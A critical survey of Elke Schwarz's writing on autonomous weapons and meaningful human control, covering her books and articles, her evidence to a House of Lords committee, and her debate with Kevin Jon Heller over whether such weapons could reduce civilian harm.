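# Reception and criticism of Elke Schwarz's work on autonomous weapons

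## What Schwarz argues about autonomous weapons

Elke Schwarz is Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Elke Schwarz*, Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that presses for limits on robotic weapons. She studies how military technology affects the moral judgement of the people who use it. Critics have mainly responded to three of her works: a book, an article on human control, and an article she wrote with Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen.

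### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use definitions of this kind. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such a definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines, and that some of these weapons have been in service for decades. In 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on similar wording for lethal autonomous weapons, but added that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

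Writers on the subject also classify weapons by the human's role. A person in the loop takes part in each targeting decision. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can override it, while a person out of the loop can neither supervise nor override it after launch. The American definition still counts a weapon with a supervisor on the loop as autonomous.

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war, including whom and what an army may attack. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Many governments and campaigners want to add a standard of meaningful human control, which would require people to understand, control and take responsibility for the use of force, but nobody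 has settled what that involves in practice.

### *Death Machines*: how to kill well

In *Death machines* (2019, first published in 2018), Schwarz challenges the whole debate about the ethics of drones and autonomous weapons, including the terms that both sides share. She starts from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that modern societies had let the upkeep of biological life push aside politics proper, by which Arendt meant people speaking and acting together about the world they share. She combines this with Michel Foucault's concept of biopolitics, which is government that takes the life of a population as its object. Schwarz had already joined the two thinkers in her doctoral thesis, *The biopolitical condition* (2013), to criticise the ethical case for high-technology violence against terrorism.

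Schwarz argues that if the business of politics is to keep a population alive and healthy, an enemy starts to look like a disease and violence like a treatment. One chapter is titled "Prescription drones". People ask technical questions about a treatment, such as whether the dose is right and how precise the instrument is. Ethics is then reduced to a procedure for answering these questions, which Schwarz calls "ethics as technics", and a machine that follows procedures without error begins to look like the ethical choice. She concludes that the debate is now about how to kill well and no longer about whether to kill.

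This claim is about a frame of mind, which makes it hard to test. On Schwarz's account, a critic who answers with casualty figures has already accepted the frame she objects to. Part of what she describes also has an older explanation. IHL deliberately sets aside whether a war is just and regulates only how the parties fight it, and it did so long before drones existed. Schwarz must also show that technology has spread this habit from law to moral thinking at large. The drone debate gives her some evidence for that, though a change in how people argue is weaker evidence than a change in what they do.

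### The 2021 article: three limits on the operator

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz turns from the debate to the human operator. She begins by rejecting the instrumental view of technology, which treats a technology as a neutral tool that carries out its user's will. On that view, a rifle does what the shooter wants, so the shooter is responsible for what it does. Schwarz grants that this view works well enough for rifles and tanks, but thinks it fails for neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, because an engineer can set the goal and still be unable to follow how the program reaches it. Her example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose programmers said that its moves were out of their hands.

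Schwarz replaces the idea of the weapon as a tool with what the literary theorist Katherine Hayles calls a cognitive assemblage, a network of sensors, software, hardware and people, including the operator, in which each part affects what the others decide. Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, replies that they merely execute rules people have given them.

Part of Schwarz's case concerns targeting software that still relies on a person to trigger the attack, and so falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Her examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find potential targets in drone imagery, and ATLAS, a project to let the US Army's ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand.

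Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. Control over a lethal act is morally meaningful only if the person can take responsibility for it. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose term is "guidance control", Schwarz says that the person must understand herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee likely outcomes, and decide through a process that is her own.
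2. Work with AI-enabled weapons undermines these conditions through limits on how people think, on what they can know and on how much time they have.
3. The limits come in large part from the very features that make the weapons attractive, above all speed and the capacity to handle more data than a person could.
4. So no one can guarantee the conditions for moral agency, and meaningful human control may be out of reach as a moral standard.

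Schwarz's account of the cognitive limit starts from a distinction she takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. People reason deliberately about weighty or unfamiliar matters and automatically about routine ones. Automatic reasoning is fast because it plays down doubt and fits fragments of information into a familiar story. Computers encourage it, and one result is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Drawing on the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, Schwarz gives the example of drone operators who, once the technology has framed a situation, interpret ambiguous signs to fit that frame and ignore gaps in the information. She allows that training might help, but frequent software updates keep changing the system that operators have just learned.

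Her evidence here is uneven. Research on automation bias is extensive, but the "influential" 2017 study she cites to show that military personnel attribute a mind to autonomous weapons is a master's thesis. Automation bias is a problem for people who review a machine's suggestions, so once the operator is out of the loop, it can affect only the commander who decides to launch.

The epistemic limit concerns what an operator can know about the grounds for a recommendation. Schwarz points to studies in which the vision systems of autonomous vehicles detected darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably than lighter-skinned ones. If a human commander gave orders that put darker-skinned people at greater risk, an operator would probably know something of the commander's background and prejudices, and could challenge the order. But she could not see the same bias in a targeting program. Schwarz also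 cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms took 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. Investigators took years to explain the crash, by which time it was far too late to act on what they found.

She also cites two well-known stories about image classifiers, and neither is accurate as she tells it. In the first, a neural network trained on "a large number" of pictures to tell wolves from dogs learns to look for snow instead. The story comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who built in the fault on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the bad classifier at first and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students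 saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

In the second story, an army trains a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Schwarz cites a blog post by Ryan Henderson, a developer of software for inspecting neural networks. Henderson and Rothe (2017) concede in *Picasso*, their paper on the same software, that the story "may be apocryphal". They take it from a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not found an original source either. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, none of which leads to a primary source. In these versions, the network may respond to the weather, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film, and sometimes its task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones. *The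 Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the event probably never happened and that the story likely began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

None of this refutes the epistemic argument, because classifiers do pick up accidental features of their training data, and the pedestrian studies support the point without relying on folklore. But the wolf experiment, when reported correctly, partly supports the argument and partly weakens it. More than a third of a technically trained group trusted a broken system, as Schwarz would expect. Most of them changed their minds after using a simple explanation tool, which suggests that some of the opacity can be removed. However, an operator with only seconds to decide may not be able to use such a tool.

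Time is the last of the three limits. Schwarz's example is a pair of weapons, Phalanx and SeaRAM, which finish their work within a few seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. She also argues that systems that predict and recommend exert a subtler pressure by creating a sense of urgency, which makes acting feel more natural than deliberating. Phalanx and SeaRAM are indeed that fast, but navies use them chiefly to shoot down missiles closing on a ship, where a human veto would seldom spare a life. A weapon that searches for people does not have to work that fast, so the example is weaker evidence about the cases that trouble Schwarz most.

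Schwarz is "doubtful" that the control morality requires can survive under these conditions. She does not want to discard meaningful human control as a legal concept, since it can still secure a minimum of human involvement. She is more worried that soldiers who hand over hard decisions will lose the skill of making them. She says this "may well" happen, but cites no measurements of it.

### "Crimes of Dispassion": cold killing

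In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) respond to the argument that machines should behave better than soldiers because soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear, which machines do not feel. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made this argument, and in 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could improve compliance with international humanitarian law. Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes atrocities, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was dispassionate.

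They call it systematic killing, meaning violence organised by classification, calculation and routine. They are concerned about "intensified systematization", where sorting people and optimising their elimination become paramount. They do not object to military organisation as such, and they note that the rules of war are themselves a system.

They turn to the social psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part. His work with Lee Hamilton began from the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. In 1973 Kelman asked what weakens people's normal inhibitions against violence and named three processes, which he later restated in *The policy context of torture* (Kelman, 2005). Authorization relieves individuals of the duty to make their own moral choice, because a legitimate authority has ordered the violence or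 let it be known that it approves. Routinization turns the act into a job with steps, so that people attend to each step and have no occasion to consider the whole. Dehumanization excludes the victims from the perpetrators' moral community. Kelman thought that the perpetrator is dehumanized as well, since someone who only obeys and repeats loses personal agency.

Renic and Schwarz look for these processes across a long stretch of history. In the Boer War, British forces swept the countryside and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps, coloured triangles on prisoners' uniforms marked the category the guards had assigned them. Renic and Schwarz say they claim no moral equivalence between genocide and the use of autonomous weapons, and they repeat this in their conclusion. They use the extreme cases to show a process that also occurs elsewhere in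 much milder form.

Vietnam is one of the more recent cases. Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company, tried to run the war by numbers, chiefly the body count. More enemy dead was supposed to mean victory, so units had a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing could pass for one. Wayne Smith, a US medic, remembered the system as "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz cite estimates of 1.1 million to 3.8 million violent deaths, including both civilians and combatants.

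Using archives and a survey of a representative sample of veterans, *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities* traces some American atrocities in Vietnam to units with strong social ties and weak discipline, where informal norms drifted away from official policy. Those crimes came from too little system, which complicates the case. Kelman's thinking also grew out of My Lai, so the Vietnam War illustrates his account but cannot independently test it.

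The US drone programme is the more recent case. Officials first justified targeted killing as a response to confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but the standard slipped as strikes became routine, and the journalist Ryan Devereaux described the targets as a "never-ending stream of nobodies". Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms. An intelligence source told reporters that analysts knew a target only as a "selector" and stopped using the person's name. Renic and Schwarz add in a note that this dehumanization occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many drone operators have described intimacy with their targets and psychological strain. People piloted the aircraft remotely and made the decisions, so the programme shows that systematic killing does not depend on autonomous weapons, as Renic and Schwarz accept.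 It does not show how much autonomy would add.

They argue that autonomy intensifies all three processes: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Authorization no longer needs an order from above, because people of any rank defer to a machine that seems neutral and better at reasoning. Routinization deepens as designers, programmers and operators each handle only part of the task. War always leaves doubt about who someone is, which may lead a soldier to hesitate and hold fire, but a system built for speed removes that opportunity. Dehumanization becomes part of how the weapon works, because the software identifies people as targets through statistical patterns that may have little to do with what they have done or intend to do.

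Renic and Schwarz's application of Kelman's account to autonomous weapons is weakest on authorization. Kelman argues that authority makes subordinates feel that someone else has taken over the moral choice. Automation bias, by contrast, is misplaced trust in a computer's accuracy. An officer can believe that the software has identified a man correctly and still feel that the decision to kill him is hers. Renic and Schwarz treat authorization and automation bias as alike but give no evidence that people experience them the same way.

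Research on dehumanization partly supports Renic and Schwarz. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Valdesolo, Graham and Rai report five experiments that found what the title states. Instrumental violence is harm that people do as a means to some further end, while moral violence is harm that they believe to be right in itself. The finding fits the cold, calculating killing that Renic and Schwarz describe, but it supports them less where soldiers think that their enemy deserves to die.

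The article combines two kinds of argument. The consequentialist argument, which judges acts by their results, is that autonomous weapons will wear down restraint and lead to more wrongful killing. The deontological argument judges acts by duties or dignity, whatever the results. Renic and Schwarz say that people should not be prey to systems that cannot weigh their moral worth, and that the wrong lies in the process of targeting, even if a remotely piloted drone would have killed the same person with the same missile. Proof that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians would weaken the first argument but not the second.

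## How her work has been reviewed and used

### Reviews of *Death Machines*

Reviewing *Death Machines* in *International Affairs*, Emil Archambault (2019) called it "fascinating, stimulating, and at times frustrating", and mostly agreed with it. He admired its biopolitical reading of Arendt, which Schwarz extends to Arendt's writing on violence. On this reading, people turn to violence to fill the gap left when administration replaces politics. Archambault thought this argument, which takes up more than half of the book, deserved a book of its own.

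Schwarz gets to weapons late in the book and offers few specifics. She moves between remotely piloted drones, robots that work alongside soldiers, and the fully autonomous weapons expected in the future, and says little about how armies use any of them. Archambault remarked that the book deals "rather tangentially" with both ethics and violent technologies, the two subjects in its subtitle.

Archambault also explained why Schwarz would write so abstractly. In her view, anyone who debates the particular ethics of a drone or an autonomous weapon has already accepted a politics that treats people as biological specimens to secure and manage. A careful comparison of weapon types would therefore be one more discussion of how to kill well. By staying abstract she "remains true to the guiding argument", though he expected some practically minded scholars of war to dislike this approach.

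That makes the book consistent, but the differences between the weapons still matter. A drone crew decides on each strike, whereas nobody chooses an autonomous weapon's particular target after launch. If both damage moral thought equally, autonomy is not the cause, and the book is a criticism of high-technology killing in general. If autonomy makes the damage worse, Schwarz has to compare weapons to show it.

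Archambault singles out a passage about the software that military planners use to estimate casualties and acceptable levels of risk. Schwarz argues that such calculations leave out whatever is hard to count, such as lost limbs, psychological injury, the effect on social life of drones flying overhead, and the destruction of property with symbolic value. A defender of the software could respond by counting more kinds of harm, although Schwarz would presumably see that as repeating the same mistake.

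Her 2021 article on human control answers about half of Archambault's complaint. It discusses particular American programmes and how they could affect the operator's judgement, but it groups different kinds of system together. With Project Maven and ATLAS, a person decides whether to fire, while Phalanx and SeaRAM can fire by themselves, but mostly at incoming missiles. None of the four is a clear case of a weapon that searches for people and attacks them unaided.

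The article contains a better reason than Archambault's for treating these systems together. If an operator approves whatever the software proposes, a person in the loop adds little, and an autonomous weapon differs less from a recommendation system than the definitions suggest. But if that is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of the problem in place.

Campaigners were less bothered by the book's abstraction. In Drone Wars UK's *Book Review*, Joanna Frew warned that people unfamiliar with political theory would find the book "at times quite dense", but called it essential reading for anyone who works on drones, autonomy and AI. She valued it because Schwarz asks how violent technologies came to look like the right way to deal with threats to society. Drone Wars UK belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so it had good reason to welcome the book. Frew's praise is better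 evidence that campaigners find the argument useful than that it is correct.

### "Crimes of Dispassion" and Gaza

A short Utrecht University summary of "Crimes of Dispassion" repeats Renic and Schwarz's argument that computerised killing dehumanizes both the people who carry it out and their targets, whom a machine may wrongly identify as combatants. It applies the article to targeting in Gaza in a single sentence about Habsora, or "the Gospel", an Israeli system that, according to the summary, has led to an unprecedented number of targets and to civilian harm. For more detail, it refers readers to two posts on the law blog *Opinio Juris*, one by Renic and Schwarz from December 2023 and one by Schwarz from March 2024.

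Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI* describes Habsora as a system that uses machine learning to designate targets for a bombing campaign. It is not an autonomous weapon, but the case is still relevant because Renic and Schwarz had already used the piloted American drone programme as an example of systematic killing. Gaza therefore provides more evidence about how people work with targeting software than about what happens when weapons operate without human control.

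Schwarz told Computer Weekly that "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny will be the norm". The most important evidence on whether she is right would be how long the people who approve targets spend on each one, and how often they reject one. The Gaza Ministry of Health had counted more than 30,000 dead by the time of the article, but that total cannot show which strikes began with Habsora, or whether analysts without it would have chosen more carefully.

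### The House of Lords inquiry

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. Three months later, in *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, Schwarz urged the committee to use a precise definition and recommended the ICRC's. She called an earlier British definition "far too broad and elastic". Her own opening sentence is even broader, describing autonomous weapons as systems with "some level of autonomous processing", which would include a drone that only steers itself. Archambault's complaint about mixed categories also applies to this evidence, at least until Schwarz turns to the ICRC's wording.

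Much of the evidence condenses the 2021 article, but Schwarz also raised a practical problem with testing. An army can fully test a weapon only in battle, and the software needs frequent updates to keep up with a changing environment. She asked whether any commander could know enough about the system to remain responsible for it if each update requires new checks, perhaps daily.

Her firmest conclusion was that nobody could, at that stage, use autonomous weapons responsibly against people or on fast-changing battlefields, except in a narrow, technical sense of "responsibility". In 2022 she had joined a Royal Air Force workshop on the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI, and afterwards she thought the military was unlikely to satisfy them in many cases. She wanted the ministry to use the principles to restrict the weapons, and warned it against treating a list of principles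 as proof of ethical conduct.

Schwarz also told the committee that AI was nowhere near able to operate reliably in uncertain surroundings, and that there was little evidence it would overcome its limitations. Technical progress could weaken this claim more than any other part of her evidence, and AI has advanced enormously since April 2023. General progress does not prove that a weapon can distinguish fighters from civilians, but her argument about responsibility is less vulnerable if it does not depend on AI remaining unreliable.

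The committee reported in December 2023, after hearing 35 witnesses and receiving nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). It asked the government to define autonomous weapons, ensure human control from design to deployment, and lead work on an international agreement prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. The committee wanted "the retention of human moral agency" to be at the centre of that agreement.

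Some of this resembles what Schwarz had asked for, and the committee's report also quotes a remark that she quoted in her evidence. Carlos Sorreta, a Philippine official, said at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 that delays in armed conflict are "critical breathing spaces for diplomacy to work". Schwarz was at the summit, and in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* she recalled that only one delegate, from the Philippines, had spoken about what AI could do for peace.

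The overlap with Schwarz's submission is not evidence that she influenced the committee. The committee may have found Sorreta's remark in her submission, but Sorreta made it at an international summit, and many other people could have passed it on. The call for a definition is even less telling, because governments and campaigners had argued about definitions for years. The committee's own summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), does not mention Schwarz.

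The committee was also more hopeful than Schwarz about human control, the issue that matters most to her. It thought that whether human control was sufficient depended on things a ministry can adjust, such as the operators' training, the system's transparency, and where and for how long it is used. It wanted operators to have enough knowledge and confidence to override the machine. Schwarz doubts that training can secure this when the software keeps changing and the operator has seconds to act. The committee shared her aim of preserving moral agency but did not accept her reasons for thinking it may be impossible.

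In February 2024 the UK government refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) says that others would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it calls "a threat to UK Defence interests". It also objects that the committee's definitions describe what a system could do, and so might cover a weapon whose controls prevent it from ever acting autonomously. This is a fair objection to a ban based on a definition alone, but it does not show that a definition is impossible or useless. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had suggested the inquiry, complained in April 2024 that the government was still resisting a definition. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2024) records him saying that the lack of one allowed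 ministers to assert that the UK neither had nor wanted fully autonomous systems.

The government was more willing to discuss human control. It promised "meaningful human control" and said that qualified people would exercise judgement at many points in a system's life, including some far from the people who deploy it. It also agreed that operators need proper training and said that officials should review a weapon again whenever an update materially changes it. Repeat reviews partly address Schwarz's question about testing, though how well they work depends on whether reviewers can keep pace with the updates.

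Spreading control over many people also encourages what Renic and Schwarz call routinization, in which nobody has to consider the whole task. The UK government treats the same division of labour as a safeguard and says the chain of command is how accountability is assigned. A clear chain of command can establish whom to blame afterwards, but it may not make anyone stop and think beforehand, which is what Schwarz means by moral agency.

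Schwarz was disappointed by the government's reply to the committee. She told Computer Weekly that "the problem of ethics is entirely under-addressed", and that officials now use a thin idea of "responsibility" in place of harder moral questions. She added that Western governments can use the word to cast themselves as responsible and China or Russia as irresponsible, and so dismiss criticism of their own weapons. The reply partly supports her. Ministers answered the committee's worries about unethical behaviour by saying that existing law already prohibits it, which treats an ethical question as a legal one. They also said that potential adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible". But most of the committee's recommendations concerned policy and procedure, so a reply in those terms is unsurprising.

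Computer Weekly reports in the same article that Schwarz and Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK both noted that the UK government highlights Israel as a "key partner" on military AI. That phrase overstates what the government wrote. Its passage on international cooperation uses "key partners" to refer particularly to the United States, the Five Eyes intelligence allies and NATO, and lists Israel among 16 "likeminded nations" in a group called the AI Partnership for Defense. Israel's place on that list still supports Schwarz and Burt's complaint that Britain was cooperating with Israel on military AI during the war in Gaza.

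### Responsible AI and the UN talks

By the end of 2024, Schwarz had turned this dissatisfaction into a broader argument on the ICRC's law and policy blog. In *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (Schwarz, 2024), she argues that military AI is hard to govern because the software keeps changing, investors want fast returns, and the systems tend to spread. Most of her examples are systems that help people choose targets, and she says the problem extends beyond fully autonomous weapons.

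The argument about change builds on her evidence to the Lords. Drones reportedly need updates every six to 12 weeks to stay effective, and Schwarz expects more complex AI systems to need them more often. Each substantial update can break something that worked before, so an army must keep testing and be willing to leave a system unused until the tests are done. New kinds of AI also bring new faults. Bias and automation bias were already problems, for example, and large language models added invented answers and a strong temptation to treat the software as a person. She therefore concludes that people can see where the red lines should be only once a system is in use.

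That conclusion is too strong. Schwarz herself had told the Lords that nobody could responsibly use autonomous weapons against people at that stage, and a government could ban such use without waiting for the next version of the software. Constant change is a much better argument against certifying a system once and trusting it for years.

Her second reason is the money invested in military technology start-ups, which she puts at some $130 billion of venture capital since 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of start-ups fail, so investors need very large returns from the few that succeed, and they need them sooner than traditional defence investors do. Schwarz argues that this rewards exaggerated promises and quick contracts, and that investors spend heavily on lobbying and hiring former officials. She concedes that these start-ups still have a relatively small share of the defence market. A financial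 motive is a good reason to ask for independent evidence before believing a seller's claims about saving civilians, though it does not show that the product is unsafe.

The last reason is the most speculative. Schwarz quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1988 that "every machine is expansionistic", and argues that AI works best when more of the world has been fitted to it. Self-driving cars, for example, would in theory work perfectly if every pedestrian carried a sensor. Once a system is everywhere, people stop asking whether to use it and ask how to use it more widely. In war, she thinks it "highly plausible" that armies will move from recognising known targets to discovering new ones, as software marks people as suspicious across whole regions. Her precedent is the "disposition matrix", which the United States used to produce targets in the early 2010s. It shows that officials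 can build such a list, but they did so without today's AI. Anders's claim about every machine is too general to show that AI makes such lists more likely.

Schwarz applauds the international meetings on military AI, but says "responsible AI" will remain a chimera unless governments are willing to go without AI where its risks exceed its benefits. She has a stake in the outcome as Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. By February 2024, governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons had instructed a group of experts to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025, according to the UK government. The mandate did not specify the kind of instrument.

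## Whether autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm

Whether the risks of autonomous weapons exceed their benefits depends partly on whether they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, expects that one day they will. He made the case in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023. In May 2025 the journal published two replies, one by Schwarz and Renic and one by the lawyer Marta Bo, and Heller closed the symposium with a rejoinder.

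### Heller's case

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and fear, and does what he means to do. He wants machines compared with real soldiers instead. Under his test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would. Once it can, the only remaining objections, in his view, are deontological. He adds that the law would require a state to use the weapon in place of soldiers if doing so would spare civilians.

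Heller's argument goes further than Ronald Arkin's argument about rage and fear. Heller holds that emotion is only one reason soldiers err, and he draws on decades of psychological research to show the others.

In one study of bias, American military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun. In a study of fatigue, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants. In another, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target in error. Fear has a similar effect. When researchers made police officers highly anxious and had them face suspects who were either armed or surrendering, the officers' errors almost doubled, and they shot about one in five of those surrendering.

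Heller also cites cases from real operations. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the captain had decided it was hostile. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. One estimate attributes 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification. Training does not seem to help much, since experienced officers in a realistic simulation of naval air defence showed the same biases as trainees.

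This is good evidence that soldiers make many mistakes, some of them hard to prevent, but it is weaker evidence for replacing soldiers with machines. Several of the worst cases involved people working with machines, and Heller cites the *Vincennes* a second time as an example of a crew that ignored correct information from its combat system. A high human error rate also does not show that a machine's would be lower. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, complained that a systematic comparison of the two was "completely absent" from the debate, and sketched how one might begin, using two scenarios. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, still described the matter as an "ongoing debate" and took no side.

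Heller's 2023 article cites Schwarz in support of his argument. He quotes her 2021 article on automation bias and refers to it again on the speed of future combat. Both doubt that people can supervise autonomous weapons properly, which Schwarz takes as a reason to restrict the weapons and Heller as a reason to give up on the supervision. He argues at length against others, such as Human Rights Watch, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. Schwarz shares the position he objects to, but he criticises her by name only after she replies.

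### A real soldier against an ideal machine

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are "cognitively and morally flawed" and praise Heller for saying so. They also agree with him that putting a supervisor on the loop solves little. But they object that he scrutinises soldiers much more closely than machines. Citing the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, they ask for soldiers to be compared with how autonomous weapons actually behave.

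Schwarz and Renic object that Heller compares the soldier with an ideal machine that perceives the world accurately, understands rationally and quarantines its negative emotions. They take this description from Heller, but he was describing the idealised human whom his opponents have in mind. His test does not require an ideal machine either, since a weapon with many faults would pass if soldiers had more.

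The complaint is stronger where it concerns Heller's evidence. To show that machines can recognise things as well as people can, Heller cites an accuracy of 94.78 per cent, achieved by the Chinese company Malong Technologies. He took the figure from the legal scholar Elliot Winter, and Schwarz and Renic trace it to the company's own material. It measures how well software sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories. Heller wanted to show that a weapon could recognise a uniform, but shop photographs are clear and well lit, while a soldier in combat may be poorly lit or trying to hide.

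Heller's other figure, "nearly 95%", comes from PatScan, a weapon-detection product. He uses it to argue that a machine would be good at telling real guns from toys. Schwarz and Renic point out that the number originated in a promotional video, and that the company designed the product to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. The figure describes how surely the system recognises certain types of weapon, such as semi-automatic rifles. It doesn't include how often the system mistakes a harmless object for a gun, the error that would kill a civilian. In a crowd where few people are armed, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than true ones. Overlooking this is an instance of base-rate bias, which Heller himself lists among human failings.

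Schwarz and Renic cite a February 2024 *Bloomberg* report that operators working with Project Maven can sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. The figure supports the fear that review becomes a formality, but it does not show how many of the 80 were wrong, how many the military went on to attack, or how a slower team would have done. It also does not describe an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves each target. It is no better evidence that machines identify targets badly than Heller's figures are that they do it well.

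The rest of their technical case relies on sources from 2024 or earlier. They argue that training data for war will be scarce, artificial or wrong, that software struggles to recognise what people are doing, and that small differences between training and the battlefield can cause errors. They also write that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings, which is no longer true. Their point about unfamiliar conditions is less dated, because an enemy who learns what the software detects can change his appearance or feed it false information.

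There is still little evidence about newer systems in use. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from a European think tank, mentions "preliminary evidence" that advanced language models make overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations. This fits what Schwarz and Renic expected. However, a language model that advises a headquarters is quite different from software in a weapon that picks its own targets, and an overconfident model may still be right more often than a frightened soldier. Applying Heller's test would require error rates for both under the same conditions.

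### Heller's rejoinder

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that companies exaggerate, and says that states must not let them decide whether a weapon is lawful. He thinks machines may need decades to match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and may never do so, but could outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future. He holds that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon passes the test.

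In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before these weapons complied with international humanitarian law better than soldiers ever would. Now he calls it "at least possible (not certain)" that they will eventually distinguish lawful from unlawful targets better than soldiers in many situations. He still predicts that it will happen. The new wording is much easier to defend, but it gives much less support to a government that wants to buy the weapons now.

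On data and testing, Heller replies that soldiers have the same problems. They too carry biases into battle, and no army can train them for every situation they may meet. He thinks machines have an advantage in training because they don't need breaks for food, sleep or family visits. Their training also doesn't have to imitate noise, heat, exhaustion and the fear of death, as exercises for soldiers must.

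He is right that an exercise cannot make a soldier believe he is about to die. But machines are also hard to test realistically, because a designer has to anticipate the smoke, damaged sensors and deliberate deception that could mislead them. A software fault is also present in every weapon that runs the software, whereas a tired soldier's misjudgement is usually his own.

Heller adds that researchers have removed bias from AI in several civilian fields, but nobody has found a reliable way to do the same for soldiers in combat. This is probably his best argument about the long run, since developers can at least inspect a program, correct it and test it again, although they must first notice the problem. *War criminality* (2022), published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, points out that algorithms notorious for racist and sexist results were not malfunctioning.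 A test that looks only for malfunctions would therefore not have detected their bias.

The burden of proof is a safeguard in principle, but the state that wants the weapon would also run the tests, hold the data and have military reasons for keeping both secret. Heller does not say who would check the state's conclusions.

### Could any evidence change their minds?

Heller ends by saying that his own view is a prediction, which events could prove wrong. He thinks the views of his three critics, Schwarz, Renic and Bo, cannot be proved wrong in this way, because they treat people as "inherently superior to machines, now and forever". He also complains that Schwarz and Renic never make clear whether they reject the comparison between soldiers and machines or accept it and expect machines to do worse. If they reject it, they would have to oppose a weapon even if it saved civilian lives, but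 if they accept it, better machines ought to change their minds.

Schwarz and Renic take both positions in their reply. At one point they write that judging people and machines by the same standards of effectiveness "makes no sense", and that the gap between them puts autonomous weapons permanently outside the human institution of law. They offer this partly as an interpretation of other critics, but they clearly sympathise with it, and no accuracy figure could count against it. Later they argue that the weapons would fail even if results were all that mattered. Evidence could count against this second argument, and they say that better data and hardware will probably solve some of the problems, that others may remain, and that the matter is "an open question".

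Heller is right that Schwarz and Renic never say what their position would be if autonomous weapons harmed fewer civilians than human troops do. Anyone who opposes the weapons both for their results and on grounds of dignity and duty ought to answer that question. The consistent answer for Schwarz and Renic would be to drop the first argument and keep the second. Sparrow, who also thinks these weapons are wrong in themselves, has been more direct. He grants that there would be a strong consequentialist case for them if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops.

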